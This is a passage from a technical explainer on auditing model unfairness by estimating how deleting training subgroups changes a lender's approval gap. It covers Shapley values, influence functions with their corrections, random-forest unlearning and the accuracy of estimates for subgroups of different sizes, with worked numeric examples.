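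Hu and colleagues derive the size of the effect for linear regression. Suppose the data contain c identical copies of a row, each with leverage h, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a row pulls the fitted line towards itself. The effect on a prediction of deleting all the copies, divided by the effect of deleting one, is:

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

This ratio is always greater than c, so the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects, which Hu and colleagues call amplification. For two copies, the ratio is 2.25 when each has a leverage of 0.1, and 10 when each has a leverage of 0.444, the same as the ratio between 0.50 and 0.05 in the lender's case. It grows without limit as the leverage approaches 0.5.

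They also prove that the reverse can happen, which they call cancellation. Two rows can each have a large effect in the same direction, yet deleting both changes the prediction less than deleting just one. A lender could likewise find that two subgroups with contributions of 0.3 and 0.2 contribute only 0.25 together. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives a reason for such results in regression. The exact effect of a deletion on a coefficient is a ratio whose numerator and denominator each add up across the deleted rows, but the ratio itself doesn't.

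Describing contributions as shares of the disparity is misleading because they can sum to more than 1. Deleting any one of Surve and Pradhan's five subgroups for the German data removes about 90% or more of the approval gap, so their contributions sum to around 4.5 or more. Some of these subgroups may share rows, but the contributions of disjoint subgroups can also sum to more than 1.

An auditor who suspects that two subgroups duplicate each other can delete them together. But checking every combination is impractical, since 100 candidate subgroups make 4,950 pairs alone.

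### Averaging over contexts

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, assigns subgroups values that sum to their joint contribution. It averages each subgroup's effect over every order in which the subgroups could be deleted. Deleting A first raises the contribution from 0 to 0.05, an effect of 0.05. Deleting A after B raises it from 0.05 to 0.50, an effect of 0.45. A's Shapley value is the average, 0.25. B's is also 0.25, so the two values sum to the joint contribution of 0.50.

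Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied this idea to training data and called the result data Shapley. They divide the data into n sources, each of which may be a single row or a set of rows. V(T) is the performance of a model trained on a set of sources T. With the usual scaling, the value of source i is:

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(T ∪ {i}) − V(T)] / C(n − 1, |T|)

The sum runs over every set T that doesn't contain i, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of such sets of the same size. Ghorbani and Zou show that, apart from the scaling, only this formula meets three conditions:

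- A source that never changes the performance gets zero.
- Two sources that always have the same effect get equal values.
- If the performance score is a sum of separate scores, a source's value is the sum of its values for each.

In one of Ghorbani and Zou's experiments, the data sources were 22 British health centres, whose patients' records trained a model to predict cancer. For colon cancer, the centre in Nottingham had a clearly negative value. They suggest that its patients were unusual. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham, diagnosed and healthy patients didn't differ significantly in age.

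Deleting one centre from otherwise complete data is one term in this average, with a weight of 1/22. Training on that centre alone has the same weight. An auditor studying fairness would replace V with the disparity, and a source's value would then be its average effect on the disparity across all these contexts.

The Shapley value measures something different from a single deletion, which leaves everything else in the data. It divides a total among sources when there is no reason to count one before another. That would suit a lender that bought its records from several suppliers and wanted to apportion responsibility for the gap. Two suppliers with near-identical records could not both avoid responsibility just because deleting either one's records would leave the other's in place.

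The Shapley value is a poor guide to what any particular deletion will do. Deleting subgroup A would lower the gap to 0.19, not to the 0.15 that its Shapley value of 0.25 might suggest. A and B would have the same Shapley values as they do now if their contributions were additive, with 0.25 for each subgroup alone and 0.50 for both.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) constructs a similar case with three clients who each have a Shapley value of one third. Removing client 2 lowers accuracy by a third if the clients hold different kinds of data, but has no effect if clients 1 and 2 hold the same data. The paper proves that, without assumptions about how performance depends on the data, no test that uses only the Shapley values can compare two datasets more reliably than guessing. The values are much more useful if the data consist of clean rows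 and bad ones, such as mislabelled rows, and replacing a bad row with a clean one never lowers performance.

Subgroups defined by rules can also overlap. A woman aged 50 belongs to both "female" and "aged 45 or over", but the usual Shapley value for groups requires each row to belong to exactly one group. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, show that a group's value under this method also depends on how the auditor divides up the other rows. When they split those rows into smaller groups, the value of an unchanged group fell. They prove that the only method that satisfies their fairness conditions and avoids this problem is to compute a Shapley value for each row and add up the values in the group. This also works for overlapping rules, since a row's value doesn't depend on which groups contain it.

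But row-level values depend heavily on models trained on too few rows to be useful. The formula gives training sets of ten rows as much weight as training sets of nearly all the rows, and the approval gap of a classifier trained on ten borrowers means very little. Lee and colleagues treat small sets specially because, they note, some models produce meaningful results only from large datasets.

Values can also change with choices unrelated to the people in the data. In *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, Naggita and LaChance (2025) removed some entries from nine datasets and filled in the missing entries with 12 common methods. The choice of method changed the ranking of the rows significantly. In one comparison of two methods, the rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They measured performance by accuracy, and found that simple leave-one-out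 values were unstable too, not only Shapley values. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) describes similar distortions from the make-up of the validation data, for example when that data contains more cases near the classifier's decision boundary. In a fairness audit, the held-out set therefore affects the values as well as the gap.

### Fairness scores for single rows

*Towards Algorithmic Fairness by Means of Instance-Level Data Re-Weighting* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver, 2024) adapts data Shapley to two fairness metrics, equal opportunity and equalized odds, in a method called FairShap. For each training row and each labelled case in a reference set, FairShap calculates how much the row raises the probability of classifying that case correctly, averaged over subsets of the other training rows. Averaging these numbers over the creditworthy members of one group gives the row's effect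 on that group's true positive rate. Subtracting one group's result from the other's gives the row's effect on the gap between their true positive rates.

FairShap doesn't delete subgroups but gives larger training weights to rows that help close the gap. It uses an exact shortcut for nearest-neighbour classifiers to avoid retraining on many subsets. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver consider it an advantage that the weights don't depend on the model, but this is a drawback for an auditor. The weights reflect each row's influence on a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the lender's classifier may use the same rows differently.

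The weights can still work well as a remedy. On the Adult census data, a tree-based classifier had a gap of 0.451 between the true positive rates of men and women, averaged over 50 random splits. FairShap's weights reduced the gap to 0.002 and lowered accuracy from 0.803 to 0.790. Weights from Shapley values for accuracy left the gap at 0.452, so the choice of V mattered a great deal. But a much simpler method, which gives the same weight to everyone with the same sex and label, matched FairShap on both gap and accuracy, so valuing each row separately brought no visible benefit in this case.

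*DIVINE* (Bhatt, Chien and colleagues, 2021) scores individual rows by the estimated effect of deleting them on unfairness. It measures unfairness as the sum of the absolute gaps in true positive rate and true negative rate, which ranges from 0 to 2. In a small demonstration, adding a mislabelled point to five others raised the fitted model's unfairness from 0 to 1. The mislabelled point had the largest influence on unfairness, but a harmless outlier that the model classified correctly had the largest influence on overall loss.

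Bhatt and colleagues then deleted the worst-scoring rows from several datasets in batches of 5%, retrained, and plotted accuracy and unfairness after each batch. They did the same with random rows as a control. On COMPAS, deleting the worst 10% of rows cut unfairness by almost 70% and accuracy by 2%. By Gopher's formula, this set of rows would score almost 7, close to the lender's 7.5. But unfairness was measured on the training data, which was also used to compute the scores, so the reduction on new cases could be smaller.

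DIVINE scores a set of rows by adding up their individual scores. This assumes that the rows' effects add up, which near-duplicates can violate. Bhatt and colleagues found that the assumption held for several measures as long as the set was not too large. They also found that the highest-scoring rows tend to resemble one another. In data on law students, most of the eight rows that contributed most to unfairness between men and women belonged to men with low test scores and grades who had passed their first year. When Bhatt and colleagues added a preference for variety, the list also included women with high scores and grades who had failed. Of the 5% of rows with the worst scores, 80% belonged to women, and the model performed poorly when those rows were deleted. The preference for variety lowered women's share of the deleted rows to 50%, close to their 45% share of the data.

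## How can the effect be estimated without retraining for every subgroup?

Retraining works well for one subgroup, but an auditor who doesn't know which subgroup to suspect may have thousands to try. On the German credit data, Pradhan and colleagues had 2,770 candidate rules when they allowed up to three conditions and 62,955 when they allowed six. Retraining a small neural network on the Adult census data took them more than ten seconds. At that speed, 2,770 retrainings would take nearly eight hours and 62,955 would take more than a week.

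For models with a smooth loss, such as logistic regression, an influence function can estimate how much removing the subgroup would change the model's parameters, and therefore the disparity. Random forests have no such parameters, but machine unlearning can remove the subgroup's rows from a trained forest.

### Reweighting instead of deleting

Training a logistic regression means choosing parameters θ, the weights on the features, that minimise the average loss over the n training rows:

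𝓛(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(z, θ)

L(z, θ) is the penalty for the model's prediction on row z. The influence function treats deletion as a gradual change in the rows' weights. Add a small weight ε to every row in the subgroup S, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise:

𝓛(θ) + ε Σ_S L(z, θ)

Σ_S means the sum over the rows in S. When ε is 0, θ(ε) equals θ̂, the original model's parameters. Each row starts with a weight of 1/n, so when ε is −1/n the subgroup's rows have no weight, and θ(ε) gives the parameters of the model retrained without them.

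At a minimum, the loss has zero slope in every direction. For any ε, therefore:

∇𝓛(θ(ε)) + ε Σ_S ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives:

H θ′(0) + Σ_S ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0

Here θ′(0) is the rate at which the parameters move as the subgroup gains weight. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of 𝓛 at θ̂, which describes how sharply the average loss curves. Solving for θ′(0) gives −H⁻¹ Σ_S ∇L(z, θ̂). Deletion changes ε by −1/n, so if the parameters kept moving at their initial rate the whole way, they would shift by:

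Δ₁ = (1/n) H⁻¹ Σ_S ∇L(z, θ̂)

Each training row moves the parameters towards values that lower its own loss. Removing the row moves them the other way, and further in directions where the average loss is flatter.

The last step is the chain rule. If G is the disparity and ∇G lists how it responds to each parameter, the estimated effect is:

G(without S) − G(all) ≈ ∇G(θ̂)ᵀ Δ₁

The estimated contribution is minus this number divided by G(all).

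The auditor can do most of the computation before looking at any subgroup, because the vector v = H⁻¹∇G(θ̂) is the same for all of them. Each training row then gets a score, (1/n) vᵀ∇L(z, θ̂), which is the estimated effect of deleting that row alone, and a subgroup's estimate is the sum of its rows' scores. Koh and colleagues point out that the auditor can therefore handle any subset after a single calculation with H⁻¹. However, the estimate ignores any interaction between rows.

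A similar formula covers changes other than deletion. Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, estimate what would happen if a training row had a different label or came from a different demographic group. They replace ∇L(z, θ̂) with the original row's gradient minus the altered row's gradient. Changing a label is simple because the features stay the same. To change the group, they train a generative network to translate the person's features into those of someone in the other group, so the estimate also depends on the quality of that network.

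### An example with one parameter

Suppose a lender's model predicts the same repayment probability θ for everybody. With the squared-error loss ½(θ − y)², where y is 1 for borrowers who repaid and 0 for the others, the best θ, written θ̂, is the share who repaid. If 600 of 1,000 borrowers repaid, θ̂ is 0.6.

The auditor deletes a subgroup of 200 borrowers, 180 of whom repaid. For this loss, H is 1 and each row's gradient is 0.6 − y. The gradients of the deleted rows sum to 200 × 0.6 − 180 = −60, so Δ₁ is −0.06 and the estimated new prediction is 0.54. Retraining gives 420/800 = 0.525, a change of −0.075.

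The estimate has the right sign but is only 0.8 times as large as it should be, because the formula divides by the original 1,000 borrowers instead of the 800 who remain. For a subgroup of 1%, this would hardly matter.

### Which models qualify

The derivation needs a loss with second derivatives and an average loss that curves upwards in every direction, since otherwise H may have no inverse. Pradhan and colleagues therefore assume a strictly convex loss, which has only one minimum. Logistic regression qualifies if it includes the usual penalty on large weights. In Koh and colleagues' version, the penalty adds a constant to the diagonal of H, which guarantees an inverse. The standard loss for a support vector machine has a kink, so it must be smoothed first.

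The parameters must also be at the minimum. If the lender stopped training early, the slopes were not zero to begin with, and some of the difference between the original and retrained models could come from how far each training run had got.

Neural networks don't meet these conditions. Their loss has many minima, and it may curve downwards in some directions at the point where training stops. A common fix is to add a constant to the diagonal of H, which makes the calculation possible but doesn't make the result reliable. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) used 0.01 for a network with two hidden layers, and its estimates correlated poorly with retraining.

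Another approach doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. *MAGIC* (2025) differentiates through the whole training run, tracking how a small change in a row's weight would alter every update up to the final parameters. The resulting list of derivatives, one for each training row, is called a metagradient. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) estimates that computing one takes about as much compute as training the model. A single metagradient predicts how removing any subset would change one quantity, so an audit of one disparity would need only one. The prediction is still a sum of row scores, so it leaves out interactions between rows, as the Hessian formula does.

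### Yes/no decisions have no useful gradient

The chain rule requires ∇G, but the lender's approval gap is calculated by counting decisions. A tiny change in the parameters usually changes none of the 400 held-out decisions, so the gap has a slope of zero. At the few parameter values where an applicant crosses the approval threshold, the gap jumps and has no slope. Used literally, the formula would give an estimated effect of zero for every subgroup.

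The usual solution, according to *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022), is to replace the gap with a smooth surrogate. *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2022), which uses an influence method to correct biased models without refitting them, requires the fairness metric to be once differentiable in the parameters and the training loss to be twice differentiable.

The simplest surrogate replaces each decision with the predicted probability g(z, θ) of the favourable label. For the lender it is:

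(1/240) Σ_comparison g(z, θ) − (1/160) Σ_protected g(z, θ)

For the gap in true positive rates, the averages include only creditworthy applicants. Predictive parity is harder to handle because the decisions also determine its denominator, so the surrogate would have to weight every applicant by predicted probability in both the numerator and the denominator.

Because the surrogate uses average probabilities, it can change by much more or much less than the approval gap. Suppose the lender approves applicants with a probability of at least 0.5, and a deletion raises ten protected-group applicants from 0.48 to 0.52. The approval gap falls by 10/160 = 0.0625, almost a third of its size, while the surrogate falls by only 0.0025. If the deletion instead raises 40 applicants from 0.70 to 0.90, the surrogate falls by 0.05 and the approval gap doesn't change, since the lender was already approving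 all 40.

Yao and Liu average the model's logits, which are the log-odds behind the probabilities. Logits have no upper limit, so a few very confident predictions can dominate the average. Raising one applicant's probability from 0.98 to 0.998 adds 2.3 to the logit, while raising it from 0.48 to 0.52, which changes the decision, adds only 0.16. They also take the absolute value of the gap, which has a kink at zero that a signed gap avoids.

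*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) calls the difference between a surrogate and the real measure the "surrogate-fairness gap". The paper is about training fair models, where minimising a poor surrogate can produce an unfair model. It proposes a surrogate based on an S-shaped curve. In an audit, such a curve could give most weight to applicants near the threshold. A steeper curve would follow the decisions more closely, but its gradient would be accurate only for very small changes in the parameters.

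The contribution should be the estimated fall in the surrogate gap divided by the surrogate gap, not by the counted gap. If the average predicted probabilities are 0.48 and 0.58, the surrogate gap is 0.10, so an estimated fall of 0.03 is a contribution of 0.3. Dividing by the counted gap of 0.20 would give 0.15.

### Correcting the parameters

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that the standard estimate assumes linearity twice. It assumes that the parameters move in proportion to the weight removed, and that the quantity of interest, here the disparity, changes in proportion to the change in the parameters. Corrections exist for each assumption.

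Basu and colleagues correct the movement of the parameters by keeping terms in the square of the weight change. They also make sure that the weights of the remaining rows add up to one. Let q be the subgroup's support, H_S the average Hessian of its rows, and I the identity matrix. For a deletion, their corrected shift is:

Δ₂ = Δ₁ / (1 − q) − [q / (1 − q)²] (I − H⁻¹H_S) Δ₁

Dividing by 1 − q accounts for the smaller number of rows. In the one-parameter example, this changes −0.06 to −0.075, which is the exact value. The other term is zero in that example because every row has the same curvature.

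Curvature matters when the deleted rows differ from the rest. In logistic regression, a row contributes the most curvature when its predicted probability is close to 0.5, so deleting a subgroup of borderline borrowers flattens the loss more than deleting an average subgroup of the same size, and the parameters move further. For a model with one parameter, if the subgroup has 10% of the rows and twice the average curvature, Δ₂ is 1.23 times Δ₁.

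The formula drops the loss function's third derivatives. They are zero for squared error, and Basu and colleagues found them small enough to ignore for the loss used in logistic regression. For each subgroup, the formula takes only one more multiplication by a Hessian than the standard estimate.

Gopher uses this correction, but the formula that Pradhan and colleagues print for it differs from the derivation. Their curvature term uses the plain sum of row influences, where the derivation divides that sum by the number of remaining rows. Basu and colleagues state their theorem for adding weight to a subgroup. Deletion reverses the sign of the first-order term but not the second-order term, which depends on the square of the weight change. Computing the theorem's total and then reversing its sign would therefore apply the curvature correction in the wrong direction. In the example with twice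 the average curvature, this would give 0.99Δ₁ instead of 1.23Δ₁.

A more accurate alternative is a Newton step, which uses the curvature of the remaining rows directly:

Δ_N = (H − qH_S)⁻¹ (1/n) Σ_S ∇L(z, θ̂)

In the same example this gives 1.25 times Δ₁. Basu and colleagues' formula is equivalent to the first two terms of the Newton step's series expansion. Koh and colleagues prove that the step is exact for squared-error losses, and that its error shrinks as the penalty on large weights grows. But each subgroup needs its own matrix inversion, and *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) adds that the estimate is no longer a sum of row scores. The inversion is quick for a logistic regression with 20 features, but for a model with many thousands of parameters it takes too much computation for the estimate to be a useful substitute for retraining.

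Pradhan and colleagues also describe a cheaper-looking substitute, a single step of gradient descent on the remaining data. At the original minimum the average gradient is zero, so the step reduces to:

θ̂ + (η/n) Σ_S ∇L(z, θ̂)

This is the first-order shift with the matrix H⁻¹ replaced by a single number, the learning rate η. It works if the loss curves about equally in every direction and η is suitable. In practice it was mostly slower than influence functions, and Pradhan and colleagues use it mainly to estimate the effect of editing rows.

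### Correcting the disparity's response

Heo and colleagues leave the parameter shift at Δ₁ and correct the response to it. Applied to a smoothed disparity G with second-derivative matrix H_G, their estimate is:

G(without S) − G(all) ≈ ∇G(θ̂)ᵀ Δ₁ + ½ Δ₁ᵀ H_G Δ₁

Δ₁ is the sum of the shifts uᵢ, one for each deleted row i. The added term, which Heo and colleagues call the interaction term, is half the sum of uᵢᵀ H_G uⱼ over every pair of rows in the subgroup, including each row paired with itself.

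The interaction term helps because the probability curve flattens as it approaches 1, so deleting a second set of rows adds less to an applicant's probability than deleting the first. Suppose an applicant's logit is 1, which gives a predicted probability of 0.73. Deleting either of two sets of rows would raise her logit to 2 and her probability to 0.88, and deleting both would raise them to 3 and 0.95. The first-order estimate for deleting both is a rise of 0.39, which would take her probability above 1. Adding the interaction term lowers the estimate to 0.21, close to the actual rise of 0.22.

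Heo and colleagues developed the term for losses and give it a simple interpretation for logistic regression. Two similar rows with the same label are redundant, while two similar rows with different labels complement each other because together they mark the boundary between the classes. This interpretation doesn't carry over neatly to a disparity because a disparity is one group's average minus another's, so its curvature can be positive in some directions and negative in others.

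Neither correction can replace the other. In the one-parameter example, the interaction term would leave the estimated shift at −0.06, however well it described the response. Heo and colleagues argue that their correction is safer for neural networks, because the held-out loss varies smoothly with the parameters, while the parameters may not change smoothly as rows lose weight. In their tests, it also tracked retraining better than the first-order sum.

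For a small model, an auditor can estimate the new parameters with Δ₂ or a Newton step, then run the adjusted model on the 400 applicants and count its decisions. This replaces the chain rule, the surrogate and ∇G with one pass through the held-out set for each subgroup.

### Exact unlearning in random forests

A decision tree classifies an applicant by asking a series of questions, such as whether savings exceed 500. Each question is a node, and each applicant ends up in a leaf that gives the prediction. The training algorithm usually picks the feature and threshold at each node that best separate the favourable labels from the unfavourable ones. Deleting training rows either leaves the best question at a node unchanged or switches it to another, so there is no gradient from which to estimate the effect.

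Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests*, designed a kind of forest that can delete rows without starting again. They call it DaRE, for "data removal-enabled". Its nodes store the numbers a program needs to check whether a question is still the best one:

- Each node keeps a count of its rows and of those with the favourable label, and the same counts for every threshold under consideration.
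- Each leaf keeps a list of the training rows that ended up there.

To delete a borrower, the program follows that borrower's path down each tree. At every node it updates the counts and recomputes the candidates' scores. If the current question still scores best, it moves on to the next node. If another threshold now scores better, it collects the remaining rows from the leaves below and rebuilds only that part of the tree. If it reaches a leaf without rebuilding, it updates the leaf's counts and list of rows.

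Brophy and Lowd add two restrictions to make rebuilding rarer and faster. Ordinary nodes consider only k randomly chosen thresholds for each feature, so there are fewer counts to store and update. The top few levels of each tree use random questions, whose features and thresholds are chosen without regard to the labels. The top node takes the longest to rebuild because it contains all the training rows, but a random question there needs replacing only if its threshold falls outside the range of the feature's remaining values.

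*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) lists k, the number of thresholds considered per feature, and the number of random levels as the two settings that DaRE adds to those of an ordinary random forest. These settings can change the forest considerably. For the Adult data, Brophy and Lowd used trees up to 20 levels deep with k = 5, and made the top 10 to 16 levels random, depending on how much accuracy they were willing to lose (0.1% to 1%). DaRE also trains every tree on all the rows, whereas a standard forest draws a random sample with replacement for each tree.

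Brophy and Lowd prove that deletion in DaRE is exact in a statistical sense, meaning that deleting rows gives every possible forest the same probability as training without those rows. Because training involves random choices, a particular unlearned forest can still differ from a particular retrained one, just as two retrained forests can. The guarantee covers only DaRE forests, so if the lender uses a standard random forest, the audit describes a similar model rather than the lender's own.

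Surve and Pradhan built FUME on this procedure. For each subgroup, FUME removes the rows from the DaRE forest, measures the disparity of the updated forest on the held-out set, and uses the result in place of G(without S). It uses the forest's actual decisions, so it needs no surrogate, and the loss need not be smooth or convex. Surve and Pradhan note that other unlearning methods could replace DaRE for other kinds of model, but not all of them are suitable. HedgeCut, another method they mention for tree-based models, assumes that only a tiny fraction of the data will be deleted, and a subgroup with 10% of the rows is well above that.

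### Unlearning a group in an image generator

Training an image generator can take many hours, so unlearning is more useful there. *GUDA* applies it to diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures by predicting and removing the noise in an image. The groups are object classes or artistic styles. For each group, *GUDA* starts from the model trained on all the data and briefly continues training it with two goals.

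One goal is to preserve the model's behavior on the remaining images by keeping its noise predictions on them close to the original model's. The other is to forget the group. To do this, the program adds noise to an image from the group and trains the model to remove the noise as if one of the remaining images lay underneath. It gives the most weight to those that could most plausibly have produced the noisy image.

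Models that take text prompts need a different unlearning method, because a model trained without a style would never have seen prompts describing it. The method therefore takes the prompt for an image in the deleted style and replaces the style description with that of another style, keeping the content the same. It then trains the model to respond to the unedited prompt as the original model responds to the edited one.

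A group's score is the difference in how well the original and unlearned models account for a given picture, as measured by the evidence lower bound. This bound can be computed and never exceeds the log-probability the model assigns to the picture. The same set of unlearned models can be used to score any number of pictures.

This is an approximation with no guarantee, unlike unlearning in DaRE. It identified the same most influential group as retraining did for 73% of generated pictures in a test with ten object classes, and for 46% in a test with artistic styles. Because it explains individual pictures, auditing a disparity in, say, how often a generator draws women as doctors would require generating pictures from every unlearned model and comparing the rates. The paper warns that using demographic categories as groups would need careful thought about fairness.

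### Running times

Pradhan and colleagues report that Gopher took about 1,800 seconds to compute the gradients and the Hessian for the neural network on Adult, then 56 seconds to find the three best explanations. Each retraining takes a little over ten seconds, so at most about 185 retrainings would fit in the total of 1,856 seconds. Gopher therefore saves an auditor a lot of time when there are thousands of candidate subgroups, but it is slower than retraining when there are only 50. Computing the gradients and the Hessian takes much less time for logistic regression, which has far fewer parameters.

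FUME's times for a complete search grow with the data. MEPS, in the table below, is a US survey of medical spending.

| Data | Rows | Features | FUME's running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 21 | 131 |
| Adult | 45,222 | 10 | 688 |
| MEPS | 11,081 | 42 | 2,388 |
| New York stop-and-frisk | 72,546 | 16 | 5,268 |
| California census income | 139,833 | 10 | 8,615 |

The California table has about 67 times as many cells as the German one, and FUME took about 66 times as long on it. The figures don't show the exponential growth in running time that Surve and Pradhan describe from MEPS onwards. The number of features matters separately, since more features mean more rules to test. MEPS took three and a half times as long as Adult, though they have almost the same number of cells.

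These times look less impressive compared with how long it takes to train a forest. Brophy and Lowd trained a DaRE forest on Adult in an average of 6.8 seconds, so about 100 forests could be trained in FUME's 688 seconds. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different computers and prepared the features differently.

Published speed-ups for unlearning can also overstate how much time an auditor would save. Brophy and Lowd measure speed-up as the number of single rows that DaRE deletes in the time it takes to retrain once. Averaged over 14 datasets, that number was 257 without random levels and 1,272 with the largest number of random levels they allowed. It fell to between 52 and 263 when they chose rows that forced more rebuilding. A subgroup with 10% of the Adult data has about 4,500 rows, so deleting them one at a time could well take longer than retraining. FUME saves some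 of this work by updating each affected node once for the whole subgroup. But deleting a large subgroup changes the best question at many nodes, and in the worst case, where every tree changes at the top, DaRE is no faster than retraining.

For image generators, unlearning was much faster than retraining. In the ten-class test, retraining without each class took about 207 hours and unlearning took about two, including the time to score the pictures. For artistic styles, retraining took 46 hours and unlearning took 9. The saving was smaller because the retrained models only needed fine-tuning from an existing generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5.

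### When to retrain anyway

Plain retraining is better when the auditor has only a few subgroups to test, such as one for each supplier that sold the lender its records. It is also better when the model is quick to train. A logistic regression on 1,000 rows trains in a fraction of a second, so retraining is feasible even for all 2,770 German rules. Retraining also suits large subgroups, where the straight-line estimates are least accurate and unlearning saves the least computation.

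Retraining also works for any model and avoids the approximations, since it measures unfairness from the model's actual decisions and needs no surrogate, Hessian or special kind of forest. For a neural network of moderate size, where the influence formula's assumptions fail, retraining may be the only trustworthy option.

In a large search, an auditor can use estimates to choose a shortlist and retrain only for the subgroups on it. Pradhan and colleagues do this for their top explanations, reporting the change in disparity they found by retraining. The auditor can also run the random-deletion control for the shortlisted subgroups. Three subgroups with 20 random deletions each require 63 retrainings in total, or about ten and a half minutes at ten seconds each. That is roughly a third of the time Gopher needed for its set-up on Adult.

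## How does the size of the deleted subgroup affect the estimate?

An influence function estimates the effect of removing rows by extrapolating from a slight change in their weights, so its errors should grow with the subgroup's size. A model simple enough to solve by hand shows how fast they grow.

### Deleting part of an average

Suppose the "model" is only an average, such as the average income of a lender's past borrowers. The auditor deletes a subgroup containing a share a of the rows, and the subgroup's average differs from the overall average by d. The average of the remaining rows then moves away from the subgroup's average by:

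actual shift = a / (1 − a) × d

The first-order estimate is:

estimated shift = a × d

As in the one-parameter example, the estimate is too small because it still divides by the original number of rows. Suppose the average income is $40,000, and the auditor deletes a quarter of the borrowers, who earn $52,000 on average. Then d is $12,000 and the estimated fall in average income is $3,000. The actual fall is $4,000, because the remaining borrowers earn $36,000 on average.

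| Share deleted | Estimated shift | Actual shift | Actual divided by estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 d | 0.0101 d | 1.01 |
| 5% | 0.050 d | 0.053 d | 1.05 |
| 15% | 0.150 d | 0.176 d | 1.18 |
| 25% | 0.250 d | 0.333 d | 1.33 |
| 50% | 0.500 d | 1.000 d | 2.00 |

When the auditor deletes a fraction a of the rows, the true shift is 1/(1 − a) times the estimate. It is about 5% larger than the estimate when the auditor deletes 5% of the rows, and 33% larger at 25%. The ratio doesn't depend on how unusual the subgroup is or on how many rows the data contain.

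### When 5% of the rows is a lot

In a classifier, the error depends on how much of the evidence for particular weights the subgroup supplies, and this can be far more than its support. Koh and colleagues work out the case of a logistic regression from which an auditor deletes several identical copies of one row. They compare the first-order estimate with the Newton step, which allows for the curvature that disappears along with the rows. The Newton step is larger by a factor of:

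1 / (1 − s)

Here s is roughly the fraction of the model's curvature in that row's direction that comes from the copies. If the model is just an average, every row contributes the same curvature, so s equals the support.

Suppose 8% of the lender's borrowers took out farm loans, and the model has a separate weight for farm loans. If a subgroup with 5% of all the rows consists entirely of farm loans, it contains five eighths of the evidence about that weight, so s is about 0.625. Deleting the subgroup would then change the weight by about 2.7 times the estimate. These figures assume that farm borrowers resemble the others in their remaining features and that each supplies about the same curvature. For an average over all the rows, the change would be only 1.05 times the estimate. The error in the approval gap may still be small, since the weight affects only the held-out applicants who want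 farm loans.

A penalty on large weights limits the problem by adding curvature that deletion can't remove, so s stays below 1 even if the subgroup contains every farm loan.

### Logistic models compared with retraining

Koh and colleagues compared estimates with the results of retraining on five datasets, covering hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. They used logistic regression, or the multiclass equivalent. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and retrained the model without each group.

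They chose the groups to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible. Some groups contained rows with similar values of one feature, or rows that a clustering program had grouped. Others contained rows from a single class, or rows that all had strongly positive or strongly negative scores for the same test case. Only one of the seven methods picked rows entirely at random.

The rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 in every comparison, so the estimates put the groups in nearly the right order. The estimated sizes of the effects were much less accurate, often with large errors. They were mostly too small, except when deleting the group lowered the loss on the test case. A loss can't fall below zero, so a straight-line estimate can easily overstate a large improvement.

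The Newton step came close to the retrained result on most of the datasets the team tried, though less so on the hospital data. This suggests that most of the first-order error in logistic models arises, as it does for the average, because the first-order formula uses the curvature of all the rows, including the deleted ones.

The good ordering holds on these datasets but is not mathematically guaranteed. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the estimate and the Newton step have opposite signs. This can happen because deleting rows in which two features usually occur together also changes how the model divides credit between those features, and the first-order formula misses that change. Koh and colleagues leave open why the estimate does so much better on real data.

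They also looked at groups they had not constructed themselves. In the chemical and disease data, each group was the sentences that one automatic rule had labelled, and the rank correlation for overall test loss was 1. In a dataset of sentence pairs, each group was one crowdworker's contributions, and the correlations were lower, at 0.77 to 0.86.

The labelling rules that labelled more sentences had more influence, but the more accurate rules did not. Each rule gave only positive or only negative labels, so removing one that labelled many sentences changed the balance of labels, which helped the model on one class and hurt it on the other. Deleting a large subgroup from a lender's data could have a similar effect. If nearly everyone in the subgroup repaid, deleting it makes the classifier more reluctant to approve people in general, and this alone can change the gap between groups with different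 savings or incomes.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* finds that estimates are too small, even for logistic regression, when the model has about as many parameters as the data has rows, or more. The paper proposes a rescaled estimate that takes little more computation and predicted the results of retraining better on a range of real datasets. Credit data usually have far more rows than columns, but giving each category its own column and adding columns for combinations can bring a table of 1,000 borrowers closer to this condition.

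### Why a disparity is a harder target

Koh and colleagues estimated changes in predictions and losses, not in disparities. A smoothed approval gap is the difference between two average predictions, so an error that is small relative to each average can be large relative to the gap.

Suppose deleting a subgroup raises the average predicted probability by 0.06 in the lender's protected group and by 0.05 in the comparison group, so the smoothed gap falls by 0.01. Suppose the estimated increases are 0.042 and 0.045, which are 30% and 10% too low. Both have the right sign, but together they imply that the gap rises by 0.003. This kind of sign error is most likely when a deletion raises or lowers predicted probabilities for everyone, as a large deletion often does.

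The effects of rows within the subgroup can also cancel, so an estimate near zero may mean that no row matters much, or that many do but in opposite directions. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, use half the variance of the rows' scores to measure how much their effects differ. In their experiments with a logistic regression and two neural networks, groups whose scores varied more tended to have larger errors. Their improved estimate clusters a group's rows and adjusts the weight of each cluster instead of adding up all the scores.

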